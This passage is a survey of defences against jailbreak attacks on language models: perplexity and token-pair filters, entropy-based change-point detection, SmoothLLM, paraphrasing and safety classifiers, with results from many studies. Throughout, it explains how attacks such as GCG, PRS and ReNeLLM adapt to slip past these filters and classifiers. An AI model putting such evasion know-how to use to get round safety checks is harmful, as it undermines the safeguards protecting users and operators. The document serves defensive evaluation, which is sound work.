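Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts from GCG and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest were above 200, except some whose suffix was still the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts with.

Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. A single typo can be enough for a filter to reject a prompt. A threshold of 1,000, for example, would reject the misspelt film review from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*.

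Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, the prompt's perplexity and its length. Length helps because a GCG prompt consists of a full request and a long suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short. They compared the classifier with simple thresholds using the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first:

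| Filter | F2 score, all attacks | F2 score, GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The stricter threshold of 400 catches at least as many attacks as the threshold of 1,000, so its lower score must come from more false alarms.

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people. The handwritten prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary text, and Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that their method doesn't work on them.

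Jain and colleagues tested two perplexity filters on five open chatbots, one scoring the whole prompt and the other scoring ten-token windows. Each chatbot scored its own prompts. They set each threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in their test set, so that a request without a suffix would always pass. At most 1% of GCG's prompts got past either filter.

At these thresholds, the whole-prompt filter also rejected 6.3% of harmless instructions on average, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one in ten harmless queries.

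They then tested the filters against their version of GCG with a perplexity penalty. With the heaviest penalty that left the attack usable, the prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the windowed filter's pass rate to 32%, and 52% of the shorter suffixes worked as jailbreaks. If passing and working were independent, about 17% of the shorter suffixes would do both.

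Jain and colleagues concluded that attacks struggled to adapt because the available text optimisers were too weak to keep a prompt's perplexity low while also making the attack succeed, but they left open whether stronger optimisers would change the result. Attacks on image classifiers usually overcome similar defences easily, since an image has many continuous values to adjust.

### Readable prompts pass without adapting

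An attack that already writes likely text has no need to adapt. Li and Liu applied a whole-prompt filter with a threshold of 1,000 to their logit-gap suffixes, to GCG suffixes and to strings of random characters. Each suffix was followed by a short affirmative opening. A request counted as a success if any of eight suffixes worked, and these are the averages over 13 models:

| Suffixes | Success without filter | Success with filter |
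|---|---|---|
| Logit-gap steering | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% |

The filter nearly eliminated GCG's successes but barely affected those of logit-gap steering, because logit-gap steering mostly uses stock phrases that are already likely under the model. Logit-gap steering also uses no gradients, but that doesn't explain the difference, since the filter would treat the same phrases in the same way if a gradient-based attack had found them.

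The random strings are unreadable but still pass the filter. The example in the preceding section scored 871, just below the threshold even without the ordinary text of the request. A filter that catches GCG can therefore miss other kinds of gibberish.

The earlier controls showed that most of the random strings' success comes from the affirmative opening. This also limits the filter's usefulness against GCG, because an attacker whose suffix fails the filter could send only the two-word opening, which worked about as well on its own in a single attempt.

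The scores in the table come from Llama-3.2-1B. When Li and Liu used GPT-2 instead, the success rate was 13.9% for GCG and 76.4% for logit-gap steering. More of GCG's prompts evidently passed the filter with GPT-2, and an attacker with eight attempts needs only one that passes and works. Li and Liu suggest that scoring the suffix separately from the request might catch more of their own prompts, but they didn't test this.

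Attack prompts written by a language model also pass perplexity filters easily. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports that PAIR, one such attack, succeeded on 57% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B both with and without a GPT-2 perplexity filter.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreaks that were already circulating in public, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios. They sent each prompt to six open models and tried five filter thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. All the records come from the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would be, but the result agrees with the failure on handwritten prompts in 2023. The jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below that of ordinary prompts, so a threshold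 low enough to catch them would also reject most ordinary prompts.

Filters still work well against garbled text from attacks that aren't designed to evade them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind in which an attacker hides instructions in an email to make Gemini leak a user's private information. The filter scored only the email, since the attacker controlled no other part of the prompt. One attack, a beam search unrelated to BEAST, produced garbled text. The filter detected 75% of its emails to Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms, and 68% of its emails to Gemini 1.5 Pro with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

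The filter worked best with windows of 20 tokens, detecting 81% of the garbled emails with no false alarms. It did poorly against attacks that used readable instructions. Shi and colleagues warn that a single threshold or window length may not suit every subject, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

### A filter based on pairs of tokens

The attacks in these tests were fixed, apart from the modified GCG that Jain and colleagues tried. A filter that stops a fixed attack may still fail against someone trying to get past it. Boreiko and colleagues tested for this by re-optimising five attacks against the same filter.

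The filter uses the counts of neighbouring token pairs from the preceding section, which come from a trillion tokens of text. It slides an eight-token window along the prompt and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of normal text would pass.

The threshold is much higher than 1,000 because a model that sees only one preceding token predicts text poorly and gives a tiny probability to any pair missing from the collection. Suppose a window contains eight pairs, and each ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 while each missing pair has a probability of one in a billion. If two of the pairs are missing from the collection, the window's perplexity is about 5,600 and it passes. If three are missing, the perplexity is about 42,000 and the filter rejects the prompt. The filter can therefore accept an isolated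 typo or rare name but not a cluster of strange pairs.

GCG normally produces such clusters. When Boreiko and colleagues applied the filter to GCG prompts made without regard to it, the average success rate over ten open models was 0.9%, compared with 28% without the filter. (The paper prints the average as 0.09, but this is the sum of the ten models' rates.)

### What happened when the attacks adapted

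Boreiko and colleagues then changed each attack so that it searched only for prompts that would pass. They tested the attacks on 300 harmful requests. The table gives the average success rates for four of the five:

| Attack | Uses gradients? | Success without filter | Success when adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Yes | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-Liu | No | 22% | 19% |
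| BEAST | No | 10% | 10% |

The fifth attack was PAIR, in which a language model writes the prompts. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that such attacks are considerably less successful than attacks that search over tokens.

BEAST and AutoDAN-Liu unsurprisingly lost little, since they already favoured likely text. The results for PRS and GCG are more informative because their prompts are normally garbled. Once adapted to the filter, GCG kept about six-sevenths of its original success rate and PRS more than nine-tenths.

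The four candidate tokens from the earlier example help explain why the loss is so small. If a filter ruled out the two garbled ones, A and B, GCG would pick C instead of B. The probability of "Yes" would then be 4.5% instead of 7.4%, still well above the original 1.8%. The attack can often make progress without the garbled tokens because there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each position, and many combinations remain even after a filter excludes the rarest pairs.

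These searches therefore produce garbled output by default, but not inevitably. After being adapted, GCG still used gradients and PRS still used none, but both could avoid the pairs that had made them detectable. A defender who sees few high-perplexity prompts can't conclude that nobody is using GCG.

However, the prompts that got past the filter still didn't read naturally. Boreiko and colleagues give an example from the adapted PRS attack with an odd-sounding suffix and a perplexity of 36,045, just under the threshold. The attack made its prompts only as natural as the filter required, so a person or a filter that looks for a different kind of oddity might still notice something wrong.

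Using a neural network to compute perplexity would not necessarily help. In a separate comparison, Boreiko and colleagues replaced the pair counts with language models, and the success rate was 62% either way.

These results seem to contradict the conclusion of Jain and colleagues that attacks are hard to adapt to such filters. Part of the explanation is that the later attacks faced a much looser filter. The windowed filter of 2023 rejected 8.9% of ordinary instructions, about 90 times the later filter's target rate. The 2023 study also tested only GCG, whereas the most successful attack in the later study was PRS, which is helped by a carefully written template. Together, the studies suggest that a filter strict enough to hold back adapted attacks may reject too many ordinary prompts, and that a filter people would accept is loose enough for adapted attacks to succeed.

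Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about defences in general. In their tests on Gemini, many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to the attacks.

### How many alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but attacks may be much rarer than that. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches every attack and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other prompts. Among 10,000 prompts, it raises one correct alarm and about ten false ones. The general formula is

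share of alarms that are correct = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

where a is the share of prompts that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the filter detects, and f is the false-alarm rate. With a = 0.0001, d = 1 and f = 0.001, only 9% of the alarms are correct.

The same filter would look much better in a typical experiment. Attacks made up a little over 1% of Alon and Kamfonas's test set. If a is 1.4% and the other two values stay the same, 93% of the alarms are correct. Researchers include so many attacks because they need enough examples to measure detection. A company can't expect the same share of correct alarms from its own users.

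At the average false-alarm rates Jain and colleagues measured, the whole-prompt filter would raise about 630 false alarms per attack and the windowed filter about 890. If the attacker has adapted to the filter, the detection rate d is close to zero, so almost every alarm is false at any threshold.

Only a large test can show that a filter's false-alarm rate is low. If a filter raises no false alarms on n ordinary prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 ordinary emails with no false alarms. A result such as "81% detected with no false alarms" is weak evidence of a low rate unless it includes the number of harmless emails tested.

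### Stricter thresholds and other languages

Lowering the perplexity threshold leaves an adapted attack fewer tokens to choose from, but also rejects more ordinary text. It adds little against unmodified GCG prompts, since a loose threshold already catches most of them. Against fluent jailbreaks, it achieves almost nothing until it is low enough to reject large numbers of ordinary prompts. It helps most against attacks such as the adapted PRS, whose prompts are still odd and have a perplexity just below the original threshold. However, the attacker can adapt again, and the filter will still reject more ordinary text than it did before.

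The filter can also reject prompts in some languages far more often than in others. In the translation test by Boreiko and colleagues, the pair-based filter rejected 0.3% of harmful requests in English, 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish. If it rejects harmless prompts at similar rates and 100 of the 10,000 prompts in the example are in Finnish, those 100 cause about 69 false alarms, while the other 9,900 cause about ten. A company that looked only at the overall false-alarm rate of 0.8% might not notice that the filter rejects most prompts from Finnish speakers.

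A defender could count token pairs in a more balanced collection of languages or set a separate threshold for each language. Either change would also let more token pairs pass the filter, and an adapted attack might use them.

Perplexity filters need little computation, and Shi and colleagues point out that a filter may need none of its own if it uses the protected model for scoring, because that model already computes the probabilities as it processes the prompt. A false alarm also does less harm if the filter doesn't refuse the prompt outright. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts on to other defences, such as one that paraphrases them. In the first example, with one attack and ten false alarms, only 11 of the 10,000 prompts would need a second check.

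## Detecting readable attack prompts by other signals

Perplexity filters average how unlikely each token is, and readable attacks keep that average low. Some newer detectors track how the same next-token probabilities change across the prompt. Other defences reword the prompt, assess the request, or check the model's response.

### Entropy and a running sum

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, introduce CPD (short for "change-point detection"), which looks for the place where a user's request ends and an adversarial suffix begins. At each position, it computes the entropy of the model's prediction:

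entropy = −Σᵥ p(v | text so far) × log p(v | text so far)

where v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token, while perplexity depends on how likely the token that actually follows was. If five words each have a probability of 0.2, the entropy is 1.6, whichever word comes next. After "by inject", where "ing" has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is close to zero even if the attacker writes "turbine" there. The odd word raises the perplexity immediately, but it can raise the entropy only from the next position on, where the model has to guess what could follow "by inject turbine".

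Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that high entropy in the model's next-token predictions gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from, and AutoDAN-Zhu steers its text mostly where entropy is high. A readable suffix can therefore consist of fairly likely tokens and still leave the model less certain about the next token than an ordinary request would.

The normal level of entropy depends on the model and on how a company uses it. CPD estimates this level from the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. It takes the median entropy over the system prompt's tokens and measures the spread by the typical distance from that median. It then standardises the entropy at each position in the user's message:

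standardised entropy = (entropy − median) / spread

If the median is 2.0 and the spread is 0.8, an entropy of 3.2 becomes 1.5. CPD adds these values up as it reads the message, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + standardised entropy)

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Here is an example with a threshold of 4:

| Token | Standardised entropy | Running sum |
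|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes at token five, although no single value is above 2. CPD estimates that the suffix began just after the sum was last zero, at token three.

Unlike an average, the running sum depends on token order. The sequences −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 have the same average, but the sum reaches 3 in the first and only 1 in the second.

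### How well CPD works

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD on six open models, using 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless prompts per model. The attacks came from GCG, AutoDAN-Zhu, AutoDAN-Liu, BEAST and AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write suffixes. Half of the harmless prompts were questions in many languages and half were general instructions.

The table compares CPD with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 is like F2 but weights the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct equally. A detector that flagged every prompt in this test would have an F1 of 0.67.

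| Model | F1, windowed filter | F1, CPD | AUROC, windowed filter | AUROC, CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The perplexity of the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.46 on Llama-2-7B, which is close to chance. This is partly because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with about the same perplexities as the attacks from AutoDAN-Zhu, AdvPrompter and BEAST. The result shows that CPD detects something other than average perplexity, but perplexity might work better on a company's ordinary traffic.

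CPD also locates suffixes well. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, compared with 17–46% for the windowed filters, whose windows often straddle the start of the suffix. CPD never raised an alarm before the suffix began, and the other 20.4% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. That is a large share of false alarms for a test in which half the prompts are attacks, and it would be much larger where attacks are rare.

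In a smaller test on the same model, again with matched perplexities, CPD caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts, while a windowed filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. When the harmless prompts had about three times the perplexity of the readable attacks, CPD flagged 18% of the harmless prompts and the windowed filter flagged 99%.

Most of CPD's advantage comes from the running sum rather than from entropy. On Llama-2-7B, a running sum of each token's negative log-probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for CPD. When only the highest single value was used, F1 fell to 0.73 for negative log-probability and 0.70 for entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still prefer entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it.

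### Which attacks are hardest for CPD

The running sum rises quickly for GCG suffixes, but more slowly and with more variation between prompts for AutoDAN-Zhu and AdvPrompter. These two readable attacks therefore appear to be the hardest to detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe this pattern from graphs but don't give a separate detection rate for each family.

They also tested whether CPD works on unfamiliar attacks by setting the threshold without one attack family and then testing on that family. Averaged over all five families and six models, F1 was 0.47 for CPD and 0.48 for the best windowed filter. The windowed filter had an advantage because the researchers picked the best window length for each case after seeing the results. A more sensitive version of CPD scored slightly higher, at 0.51. These averages don't show which family was hardest to detect when left out.

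Each test of unfamiliar attacks had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. This lowers F1 even if the detector works equally well, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that CPD missed most of the attacks. For example, a detector that catches 85% of attacks and flags 22% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.82 with 1,012 of each, but only 0.57 with 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. AUROC, which doesn't depend on this ratio, stayed close to 0.9 for the more sensitive version of CPD. But the windowed filters did about as well, so CPD's lead in the main test may not carry over to new attacks.

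### Random changes to the prompt

Another approach is to change a few characters in the prompt and see whether the attack still works. This should work better on garbled prompts than on readable ones, because GCG chooses an exact combination of tokens that a few changed characters can break. A readable prompt, such as a role-play, keeps its meaning despite a few typos.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of each prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each. The model responds to every copy, and a judge decides which responses are jailbreaks. SmoothLLM then returns one of the responses that match the majority verdict.

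Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama-2. When the defence used more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. The defence was weaker against PAIR, whose prompts are readable. It cut PAIR's success rate by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, though by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how quickly attacks break down. They fitted this curve to GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B after k random character changes in the suffix:

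success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The rate falls from about 30% with no changes to 4.4% with six. It never reaches zero, although the original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. PAIR's prompts need more changes for the same effect. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two models, both with 7 billion parameters.

The vote strengthens whichever outcome is more common among the copies. If the changes disable an attack in 80% of copies, a majority vote among nine independent copies blocks it 98% of the time. If they disable it in only 40% of copies, the vote blocks it 27% of the time, less often than a single copy would.

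PRS is harder to predict because it combines a readable template with a garbled suffix. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced the success of random-search attacks of this kind to near zero. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), PRS still succeeded against SmoothLLM on 68% of requests to one open model and 0% to another, and on 4% and 56% to two commercial models. The two studies used different requests, and *JailbreakBench* used a stronger version of the attack, which starts from a suffix that has already worked. The template may also matter, since its instructions remain legible after a few changes.

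SmoothLLM also makes ordinary use slower and less accurate. The model must respond to each copy of the prompt. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. Robey and colleagues avoided most of this loss by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote detected no jailbreak.

### Paraphrasing

A second language model can paraphrase the whole prompt before it reaches the target model. This should work better on garbled suffixes than on readable jailbreaks, because paraphrasing is meant to preserve a prompt's meaning and need not preserve garbled text.

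Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase GCG prompts for three models:

| Model | GCG prompt | Paraphrased GCG prompt | Request with no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect, but the target model still has to refuse the paraphrased request, and Alpaca rarely did. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10–15%.

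Jain and colleagues also tried a milder change that keeps the text the same but splits some of its tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. But it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to Vicuna from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse requests only in their usual tokens.

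*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites of the prompt with a vote like SmoothLLM's. Of the defences it compared on three models and three attacks, this one best balanced safety and ordinary performance.

Pratap and colleagues also tried both kinds of vote on their 100 readable jailbreaks. The average success rate over six models was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. Neither defence lowered the rate, as one would expect for readable prompts, but the test was weak because four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence.

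Pratap and colleagues also report that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, raising the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. The vote could have caused this, but so could chance. Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter flagged nothing, so one model's results can evidently vary by more than ten percentage points even when the defence does nothing.

### Classifiers that judge the request

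A content classifier is a model that detects whether a prompt contains a harmful request. How well an attack disguises that request may affect detection more than how readable the prompt is. A GCG suffix leaves the original request in plain words, whereas a readable attack can rewrite or hide it, which may make it harder to detect even though the text is easier to interpret.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested several classifiers against five attacks. DSN and PRS use garbled suffixes, and the other three attacks are readable. Refusal suppression tells the model not to use typical refusal phrases, SequentialBreak embeds the request in a list of questions or a game, and ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request and place it inside another task. These are the success rates on Vicuna-7B, with one defence at a time:

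| Defence | DSN | PRS | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter on the whole prompt | 1% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 on the prompt | 60% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt | 18% | 18% | 17% | 26% | 62% |
| WildGuard on the prompt | 3% | 0% | 2% | 23% | 60% |
| WildGuard on the response | 14% | 24% | 9% | 65% | 38% |
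| Llama Guard 3 on the response | 13% | 6% | 4% | 97% | 39% |

The perplexity filter stopped only DSN. It missed PRS despite the garbled suffix, probably because the long template lowered the prompt's average perplexity. WildGuard stopped nearly all the attacks that state the request openly, whether garbled or readable, but let through many of ReNeLLM's disguised requests.

Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta, caught every prompt built on one of the two fixed templates but missed most DSN suffixes and all the successful ReNeLLM prompts, so it may mainly detect familiar jailbreak wording. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard let through almost the same share of DSN, PRS and refusal-suppression prompts. This suggests that it let them through because it didn't classify some of the requests as harmful, rather than because of the attacks.

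The columns are not directly comparable because the number of attempts differed, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. Refusal suppression had 5 attempts per request, DSN and PRS 15, SequentialBreak 36 and ReNeLLM 80. The extra attempts don't fully explain ReNeLLM's success. In a single run of 20 attempts, it got past WildGuard's prompt check on 25% of requests, compared with 2% for a run of 5 DSN suffixes.

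*JailbreakBench* compares garbled and readable prompts more directly. One of its defences, Erase-and-Check, deletes up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs Llama Guard on each shortened version. On one open model, GCG's garbled prompts succeeded on 17% of requests against this defence, and readable handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 1%. Against a perplexity filter, GCG succeeded on 3% and the handwritten jailbreaks on 90%. Azure's commercial filter, like Erase-and-Check, had done better on readable prompts than on GCG's.

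The evidence on deployed commercial systems is less specific. Luo and Han left the most advanced proprietary models out of their main tests because attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs. They attribute the failures to the providers' internal safety mechanisms, but outsiders can't tell how much of the resistance comes from classifiers and how much from the model's own refusals.

Running a classifier takes extra time and computing power. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that two versions of Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt and caught 85% and 67% of the attacks in a stream of 17,297 mostly harmless prompts. Like most defences, Llama Guard does worse against attacks adapted to it, and some of the GCG suffixes in their benchmark target it.

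They then used CPD to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard. At the thresholds with the highest F1, this avoided 17–22% of the calls. Slightly stricter thresholds avoided 34–42% with the same F1 to two decimal places. However, this arrangement is designed for suffixes. A plain harmful request or a handwritten jailbreak may have ordinary entropy, in which case it isn't sent to Llama Guard.

### Checking the response

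A classifier can also check the model's response before the user sees it. This should work about equally well on garbled and readable prompts, since both must produce a usable answer to help the attacker. It can also catch decoding attacks if the company runs the model itself.

In Luo and Han's tests, the readability of prompts made little difference to response checks. Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate to 13% for DSN's garbled suffixes and 4% for the readable refusal-suppression prompts. But SequentialBreak still succeeded on 97% of requests. This may be because the harmful answer appears among harmless ones or as part of a game, so the response is disguised as well as the prompt.

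The same classifier can work better on the prompt for one attack and on the response for another. ReNeLLM succeeded 60% of the time when WildGuard checked the prompt, but only 38% when it checked the response, perhaps because the model dropped some of the disguise when it answered. SequentialBreak succeeded 23% of the time when WildGuard checked the prompt and 65% when it checked the response.

Checking both the prompt and the response helps because the two checks miss different attacks. Luo and Han used Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the response. With this combination, success rates on Vicuna were 0–4% for four of the attacks and 20% for SequentialBreak. The combination added about half a second to the response time in a test on Llama-3.1-8B.

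The same combination reduced the attacks' success by 92% on average on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer models. It also rejected 7–8% of 250 harmless prompts written to sound risky. A smaller combination, which only runs Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt, reduced the attacks' success by 85–90% and rejected 1.2% of those harmless prompts.
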